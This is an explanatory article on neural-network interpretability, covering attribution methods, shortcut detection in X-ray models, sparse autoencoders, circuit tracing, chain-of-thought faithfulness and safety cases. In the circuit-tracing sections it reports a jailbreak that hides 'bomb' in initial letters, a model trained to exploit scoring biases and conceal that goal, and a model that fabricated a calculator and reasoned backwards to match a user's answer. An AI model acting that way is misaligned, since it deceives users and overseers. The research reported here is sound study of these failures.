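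This result is about guarantees, so SHAP may still be right about some models. It also does not cover every method. The plain gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes, and most methods are right about linear models. Training in practice might also produce networks on which SHAP works well. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range.

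SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the experiments tested single pixels, whereas people usually read a heat map by region. The results for tables are more concerning, because lenders and doctors use SHAP to ask about single features.

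Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding on the exact question and running the model many times. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, about 20,000 runs will detect more than 90 per cent of models whose output shifts by over 1 per cent when those pixels change by 5 per cent, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. At 100 runs per second, the test takes just over three minutes. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so someone has to suspect those ten pixels first.

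*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when engineers retrain, and complete in the sense of ranking every pair. For example, a faithful ranking puts the growing image first for one of the two braking networks (weights of 0.8 and 0.2) and the brake lights first for the other (0.3 and 0.7). Both rankings are correct because the networks really do differ, but an engineer can't carry an explanation over from one version of a component to the next.

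### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Engineers often hope that an explanation will reveal a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as the surgical ink around skin lesions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age group. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the class linked to that cue.

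When the researchers knew about the tag and showed the faulty network tagged images, the heat maps marked it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily mistake one for evidence of a fault. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

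The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
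| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on an idea the user has defined beforehand, such as "hospital tag". Only people who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. The explanations still helped the others somewhat, since people who saw heat maps without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, but their median rating of 3 would not have kept it out of use.

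*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. A small experiment in a 2026 textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives some support to both sides. A network was trained to tell cars from cats, with a white square in the top-left corner of every training image of a car. It correctly classified 98 per cent of test images with the square and 63 per cent of those without it. On images with the square, the heat map peaked in that corner 96 per cent of the time for a gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the figures were 56 and 92 per cent.

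A bright spot over an empty corner should make an engineer suspicious, even without a warning. But the square was small and always in the same place, so this shortcut was about as easy to see as a shortcut can be. According to the textbook, these tools help only those who know to check.

Recent auditing methods mostly start with a shortcut that the auditor already suspects. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares attributions across models to find the regions linked to a shortcut. In photographs of faces, the attributions for models that had learned to rely on gender were concentrated on the lower part of the face. As the researchers weakened the link between gender and the label, the attributions shifted towards the hair. The pattern for chest X-rays was more diffuse. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*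 (2026) also uses sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows about.

### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) that networks built the same way got most of their accuracy from shortcuts.

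They suspected the data from the start. Like the earlier groups, they took images of patients with and without the disease from different places. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and other researchers had gathered the 408 positive ones from scientific articles and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. In an account from the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, Janizek explains that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

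The first check, which used no explanation method, ran the networks on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, where they lost half of their predictive performance. The drop remained when the team tried simpler networks and different labels, which left shortcuts as the best explanation. This check could not show which shortcuts the networks used.

The researchers made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted places where radiologists do not look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, arrows, image edges and the patient's shoulders.

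The team then trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This gave the team something close to a counterfactual explanation. The network had made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the data did contain real signs of disease, but it had also changed the side markers and the image borders.

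Finally, the researchers tested the suspected cues directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the classifier again. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, only four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds, by a factor of about 700.

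These figures come from individual images. In the wider study, the team audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The impossibility theorem applies to Expected Gradients. DeGrave and colleagues write that they chose the method partly because methods of this kind provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The theorem shows that this claim is too strong for local behaviour, since a slight change to a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. Their conclusion still holds because they used the maps only to form a guess, which they then tested by changing the image and running the model, much as Bilodeau and colleagues later recommended.

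It also helped that the researchers knew how the data had been put together and enough medicine to recognise that a letter in the corner was irrelevant. The cues were also visible, small and easy to move, and the researchers could run the classifier as often as they liked.

The explanation methods could expose shortcuts that testing in new hospitals would miss. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a network can pass the external test while still using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on external testing alone.

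Their approach is less suited to cues spread over the whole image, such as sharpness, because there is no patch to highlight or swap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* handles such cues by training a separate network to detect one suspected cue. If that network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the cue is available as a shortcut. The study found that sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither shortcut in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Because the method examines the data rather than a classifier, engineers can use it before they train one.

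## Can the reasons be found inside a network, or by asking the model?

An attribution scores the inputs but leaves out the steps between input and output. Researchers look for those steps inside the network or, if it is a language model, in the reasoning it writes. Both approaches have explained individual answers well. Most recent research is on language models, so it is only indirect evidence about a network that finds pedestrians.

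### Splitting a network's activity into features

Because of superposition, a single unit often responds to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. It takes the values $h$ of all the units in one layer, calculates a much longer list of feature values $a$, and then rebuilds the original values from that list:

$a = \max(0,\ W_1 h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2\, a$

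Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make this total small:

$|h - \hat{h}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number and size of the active features, so training favours reconstructions that use only a few features at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe the result as a sparse, linear reconstruction of the model's activity (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

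In the pentagon example, the filter did the first half of this job, leaving a reading of 0.69 when only feature A was present. The second half is to multiply 0.69 by 1.45 and draw an arrow of that length in A's direction, which restores the original point.

Researchers label a feature only after finding it. They read the passages of text that give it its highest values and choose a name for whatever the passages have in common, such as "Texas".

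The features an autoencoder finds are not necessarily the ones the network uses. Suppose a network stores "red" and "car" as two arrows of length 1 at right angles. If the autoencoder has a feature for each, it represents a red car with two values of 1, which add 2 to the penalty. A single "red car" feature pointing halfway between them adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If red cars are common, training will tend to create the combined feature. An engineer who monitors the "car" feature may then miss every red car, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

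### Linking features into a path

An autoencoder shows which features are active in a layer, but not how they led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing those steps, developed at the AI company Anthropic. The method uses a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but imitates a layer's calculation instead of rebuilding its input. Researchers can therefore replace the hard-to-read units with the transcoder's features, and they call the result a replacement model.

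The replacement is far from exact. The best replacement for a small 18-layer language model picked the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of test prompts. The test covered only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining differences between the replacement and the original model as error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

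The researchers can now calculate how much each feature adds to each later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$

where $a_s$ is the value of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose "Texas" has a value of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to "say Austin", while "say a capital" has a value of 2 and a connection of 0.5. The contributions are 1.2 and 1.0, which add up to 2.2. If "say Austin" becomes active above 1.5, it needs both. (The figures are illustrative.)

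An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential features. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of 10, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour than the full one. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand to make the diagram readable.

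### Testing a path by changing it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Asked to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities or worked out the state first. The graph contained both a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

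A graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with an intervention, changing a feature's value in the original model while it runs. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

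Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is automatic because of how Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered layers fixed. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, as in the Sacramento test.

They also found that the model sometimes selects a rhyming word before it writes the line. Features for words such as "rabbit" were active at the end of a poem's first line, and suppressing them changed the next line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than a single example, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

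A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked the model how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The graphs suggested that it had assembled the letters without activating the features for a harmful request, and that starting a new sentence had helped trigger the refusal. The researchers predicted that a reply without punctuation would delay the refusal, and asking for one made the trick somewhat more effective.

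As the researchers predicted, switching off the "new sentence" features made the model comply for longer, but only if they also let its attention patterns change. With those patterns frozen, as they are in the graph, the model mostly refused anyway, so the graph was missing an important part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An engineer who used the method to investigate one bad answer would probably not get a good explanation.

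The method shows what information moved from one part of the text to another, but not why the model's attention moved it. It is also poor at explaining why something didn't happen, such as the missing refusal, because a graph contains only active features. Even someone with practice usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph, plus time for interventions, and each graph covers only one token of output.

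It also helps to know what to look for. The researchers examined a model that a different team had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in an automatic scoring system and to keep this secret. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 test dialogues, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same text appeared without the dialogue format. When the researchers suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would end its poem with an unrequested verse about the poem itself fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the features affected behaviour. But the researchers knew about the hidden goal beforehand, much as the people who tested heat maps on X-rays knew about the hospital tag. They see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the calculation that matters if the problem were unknown.

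### Do the features help with practical tasks?

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect harmful requests to a language model. The alternative was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values that researchers fit to labelled examples:

$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so would work better on new tricks for disguising a request. They report that the probes built from autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which needed little compute and worked surprisingly well. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

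The features did help the team find accidental patterns in its own data, which it removed. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the linear probes might otherwise have relied on those patterns. However, the team thought it could probably have found the patterns without autoencoders, given more time.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for several tasks, including finding accidental patterns and spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a simpler method that was strong enough to be a good comparison. They do not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

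The researcher Sam Marks objects that DeepMind's test did not measure how well an autoencoder separates a model's concepts. Even if the separation were perfect, he argues, a probe that used only a few of the concepts might not work better on new inputs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests that autoencoders failed to find the right concepts. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder may have worked properly and the probe combined many weak signals.

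Marks is right that a detection test cannot show whether the features are real. A linear probe can flag a harmful request, but it doesn't show why the model complied, and someone has to suspect the problem and collect labelled examples before the probe can be built. But engineers who only want to detect such requests should use whichever method catches more of them, which here was the simpler linear probe.

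A more direct test uses artificial data for which researchers know every true feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in such a test. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real language models, but nobody has a list of those models' true features to check against.

### Words the model is ready to use

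In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a method that needs no second trained network. Their Jacobian lens translates a model's internal values into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how strongly small changes in that layer's values affect the final layer, and average the result over positions in 1,000 prompts:

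$J_\ell = \text{average of } \dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$

Multiplying the layer's current values by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that such values generally make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Like a saliency map, the lens relies on gradients, but it averages them over many prompts, which removes much of what is specific to one context.

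When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the "spider" part of the model's internal values with "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In a broader test, they applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about different facts. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap.

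Another experiment showed that a model can use the same information in two ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal values. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. An engineer who saw "Spanish" in the lens would have been wrong to assume that it controlled the continuation.

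According to Anthropic's summary, most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not depend on these word-like values. The researchers cannot predict which tasks depend on them. They warn that a harmful habit might also bypass the values if training had reinforced it enough. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit into one token, and some of its readings make no sense.

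The 70 per cent success rate improves on collections of single examples because it includes the failures. However, it applies to short factual questions, and the researchers work for the company whose models they tested. Outsiders can examine the lens's readings for openly available models.

### One sum, two explanations

A language model can describe its reasoning in plain words, and if the description were accurate, reading it would be much easier than tracing circuits. Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's description of how it added 36 and 59 with the circuits they traced.

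Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, and the graph showed two paths working at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. This method differs from both the one taught in school and the rotations used by the network that learned addition modulo 113.

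The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same two paths.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one list of academic references, the model predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "a number ending in 9 plus a number ending in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which showed that the feature affected the output, as expected from the graph.

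Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations, mostly written by people, in its training text. It learned to add by training on the answers, so its explanations don't have to match the method it uses.

The mismatch can mislead anyone trying to predict the model's errors. A person who believed the model's account would expect mistakes in sums that involve carrying. But if the estimating path were too inaccurate, the model could also get 32 + 45 wrong by ten, even though that sum involves no carrying.

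### Reasoning written before the answer

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem in steps before giving its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which are usually kept separate from the answer the user sees. Each new token depends on the text before it, so a written step can affect the answer, while a later explanation cannot.

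The steps a model writes out before its answer may not be the real reasons for it. The model calculates each token in many layers, and those calculations don't appear in the text. They may effectively determine the answer before the model writes the first step, or the answer may depend on something the text leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought to see whether they were faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

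In the third case, the problem required multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4 as the answer. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written steps went from the cosine to the answer, although it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get the cosine.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggested answer. The chain of thought for the cosine problem ended at whatever number they supplied, while the chain for the square root always reached the correct result. Anyone can run this check without access to the model's weights, which makes it practical on a large scale.

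*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses misleading hints to test 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. The researchers collected 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and checked whether the model's text acknowledged the hint:

| | Final answer acknowledges it | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought acknowledges it | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

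Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases. Reading the chain of thought would have reduced this to about one in eight. The results varied widely between models and types of hint. The share missed by someone reading the chain of thought may be higher than one in eight, since a chain of thought can mention a hint without making clear that it determined the answer.

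A chain of thought can also contain a plainly illogical step with no sign that anything is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models recognise such steps when they grade their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such an error. The researchers take this and similar results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

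However, the same model also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. If it had flagged at random at that rate, it would have caught all 13 about once in 80 attempts. The result is therefore probably not luck, but it is weaker than "13 out of 13" sounds. Grading a solution is also a different calculation from writing one, so a model might recognise an error afterwards even if nothing inside it had registered the error during writing.

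### When the written steps are necessary

The best reason for reading chains of thought anyway is that models cannot do some tasks without them. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. For longer sequences, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, according to Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens.

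A model may be able to solve a short problem within its layers, without writing out any steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with no written working, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. If the model had written out the steps, they might have played no part in producing the answer. A problem with hundreds of dependent steps would not fit within the layers, so the model would have to write down at least some of the intermediate results. An engineer can test whether the model is using a written step by changing it and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step.

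The argument is compatible with the results on hints. A hint gives the model a shortcut to the answer, so it no longer needs the written steps. A dangerous action that takes little planning might not need them either. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model carried out a long task than of why it made a simple choice along the way.

Developers also use chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

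### Hypotheses, checks and coverage

An explanation can be a hypothesis about one behaviour, a tested account of it, or part of a complete account of everything a model might do. These methods have reached different stages:

| Method | What it has provided so far |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Hypotheses about what a network represents, possibly with many features missing |
| Circuit tracing | A hypothesis about one output, for about a quarter of prompts in one model |
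| Intervention | A check on such a hypothesis, for the features and prompts tested |
| Jacobian lens | Hypotheses that passed a swap test in 54 to 70 per cent of short factual questions |
| Explanation after the answer | A hypothesis that may describe a different method altogether |
| Chain of thought | A hypothesis about one answer, which engineers can check by changing hints or steps |

None of them covers all of a model's behaviour. Marks recalls that many people valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He thinks those people should now be much less hopeful, but he never expected so complete an account himself. In his view, if looking inside models is ever going to be useful, rough and partial explanations should already be useful today.

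## What can explanations add to a safety case and to human supervision?

Most explanations cover one decision, but a safety claim covers every input a component may receive in its operating domain. Reading more explanations closes this gap slowly. A person who spends two minutes on each explanation would need 1,000 hours to cover only 30,000 cases.

Explanations are better at exposing faults in a safety argument than at completing one, because a single explanation can disprove a general claim. If engineers claim that an X-ray classifier ignores the letters at the edge of the image, one case where changing the letters changes the diagnosis disproves the claim, but no number of cases where the letters made no difference would prove it.

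### Where explanations help engineers

Engineers looking for hazards want to know whether a component depends on something it should ignore. Heat maps, counterfactuals or a readable approximation of the whole model can suggest possible dependencies, such as a pedestrian detector's reliance on zebra crossings. The engineers then have to remove the crossing from some images and rerun the detector, find out how often people cross elsewhere, and work out whether failing to detect someone there would lead to a collision.

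For debugging data, the most useful explanation is a list of the training examples that contributed most to an error. It can help engineers find wrong labels or a group with too few examples without checking the whole dataset by hand. They still have to confirm the fault, retrain the network and repeat the tests.

Experts need a ranking of how important each factor is across the whole model to check that the model uses relevant ones. But even a sensible ranking may hide that the model has a factor's effect backwards. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective could have ranked asthma as important, and doctors would have agreed. Engineers therefore also need to change each factor and see whether the output rises or falls.

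Incident investigators want to explain one decision, so a local explanation has the right scope. They can use a counterfactual to find what would have changed the output, but only if the system saved the exact input, the version of the weights and any random draws. They also need records from the rest of the system. In the Cruise crash, for example, a heat map of one video frame would not have shown that the software had misclassified the collision.

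Supervisors also need reasons for individual decisions while they can still act. For this purpose, engineers need experiments showing that people make better decisions with the explanation, as well as evidence that it is accurate.

### Taking patients off a ventilator

Some intensive-care patients breathe through a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long risks complications such as pneumonia. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built a model to help doctors decide when to remove the tube, and worked out where explanations would fit into its safety case.

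The model is a neural network that uses 25 facts about a patient, such as heart rate, sedation and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour. The safety requirement is that this prediction be timely. The researchers compared several models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.923 and the best readable model 0.827. They would have preferred a readable model if it had performed about as well. But AUC does not measure how often the network would recommend removing a tube too early.

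Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Their doctors may have removed it too early, so training on these patients might teach the network the same mistake. The team trained one network with them and one without, and the overall accuracy was almost the same. They then chose a patient on whom the two networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the network trained on the failed cases predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

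To find the training records behind this error, an engineer could delete one record, retrain the network, check whether the error shrinks, and repeat this for every record. Suppose a model simply averages the labels of five similar patients, four labelled 1 ("stay on the ventilator") and one labelled 0 ("ready"). For a new patient whose correct answer is 1, it outputs 0.8, a squared error of 0.04. Without the fifth record it would output 1 and make no error, so that record was harmful. (The figures are illustrative.)

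Retraining a network for every record would take too long, so Jia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the effect:

$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$

$\nabla L(z)$ describes how the error on training record $z$ changes with each weight, and $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ does the same for the new patient. $H$ describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights. A positive result means that counting the record more heavily in training would increase the error on the new patient.

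Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again, and the team left all such patients out of the training data. This was a reasonable choice, but the influence results come from one test patient, and three out of 15 means little without knowing what share of all the records came from such patients. They should stay in the test data, because doctors cannot tell in advance who will need the tube again, so the network will be used on these patients too.

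To check which facts the network relied on, the team used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input. Sedation had the highest average score across the dataset, followed by oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Clinicians found this ranking sensible, and it partly matched a published checklist. However, a fact that matters for only a few patients can still have a low average score.

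To test robustness, the researchers searched for counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator. The smallest changes they found that would reverse this decision altered five facts. One of these lowered a pressure setting from 10 to 5, added a successful breathing trial, and changed the ventilator's mode and two measurements, reducing the score to 0.44. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient and accept that many more patients need checking. Even for her, the search did not rule out that changing four facts could be enough.

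They suggest that counterfactuals could also help doctors plan treatment. Doctors would need to be careful, because a counterfactual describes the network and not the patient. Lowering the pressure to 5 might change the network's prediction without making her any more able to breathe alone.

The safety argument starts with the claim that the model meets its requirement, then divides it into claims about each stage of development.

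| Claim | Evidence offered | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this argument | Checks of accuracy, completeness and balance |
| The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | AUC comparison | Error rates at the chosen threshold |
| Training respected the safety requirement | Influence functions | Reasons for the other training settings |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Results for many patients |
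| The network uses relevant facts | DeepLIFT ranking, research literature and clinicians' judgement | Direction of each effect, and results for small groups |
| The software is correct | None in this argument | Conventional software checks |

Explanations support three of the six claims, but no explanation gives the rate of dangerous errors. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but not enough to assure safety, and that a model like this will often need clinical trials as well.

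### Arguing that a component is interpretable enough

Safety cases often reuse standard patterns of argument. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020), from the University of York, presents a pattern for the claim that a component is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Engineers have to show that they chose the right method, context and format for explanations. The method must provide the kind of explanation that people need and match what the component does. The context covers who receives the explanation, when and where, and the format must make sense to those people.

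Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians already work in similar steps, so they can compare the map with the scan. If the map is wrong, they know the first network made an error. If the map is right but the diagnosis looks wrong, they can question the second network, even though both networks are opaque.

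The pattern supports a claim about interpretability, but engineers still have to connect that claim to a hazard. For the eye system, they could show that clinicians who see the map catch more wrong referrals than those who see only the diagnosis. Ward and Habli left trials of the pattern with practitioners to future work.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A safety case that relies on a person to catch a component's errors needs evidence that people do catch them. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three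 with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. Adding the reported changes to this baseline gives:

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that the clinicians lost. The 95 per cent interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but a safety case could not rely on one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density, but this clue did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

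Overall accuracy combines two skills, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately by asking 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. With explanations, people accepted more of the correct advice (74.6 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent without them) but rejected less of the wrong advice (37.7 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent).

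If every rejection of wrong advice counts as a right answer, explanations raised overall accuracy from about 62 to 65 per cent. But if the AI had been right only 25 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen slightly, from 47.5 to 46.9 per cent. The explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right.

People accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong advice even without explanations, and for a safety engineer this is the more worrying figure. If a component gives wrong advice in 10 of every 10,000 cases, a supervisor who accepts wrong advice at that rate would still let 6 through. Trained operators may do much better than online participants pricing cars, but engineers would have to measure that.

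Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. In a real system, disagreement may well be a sign of error, and these participants would have ignored it.

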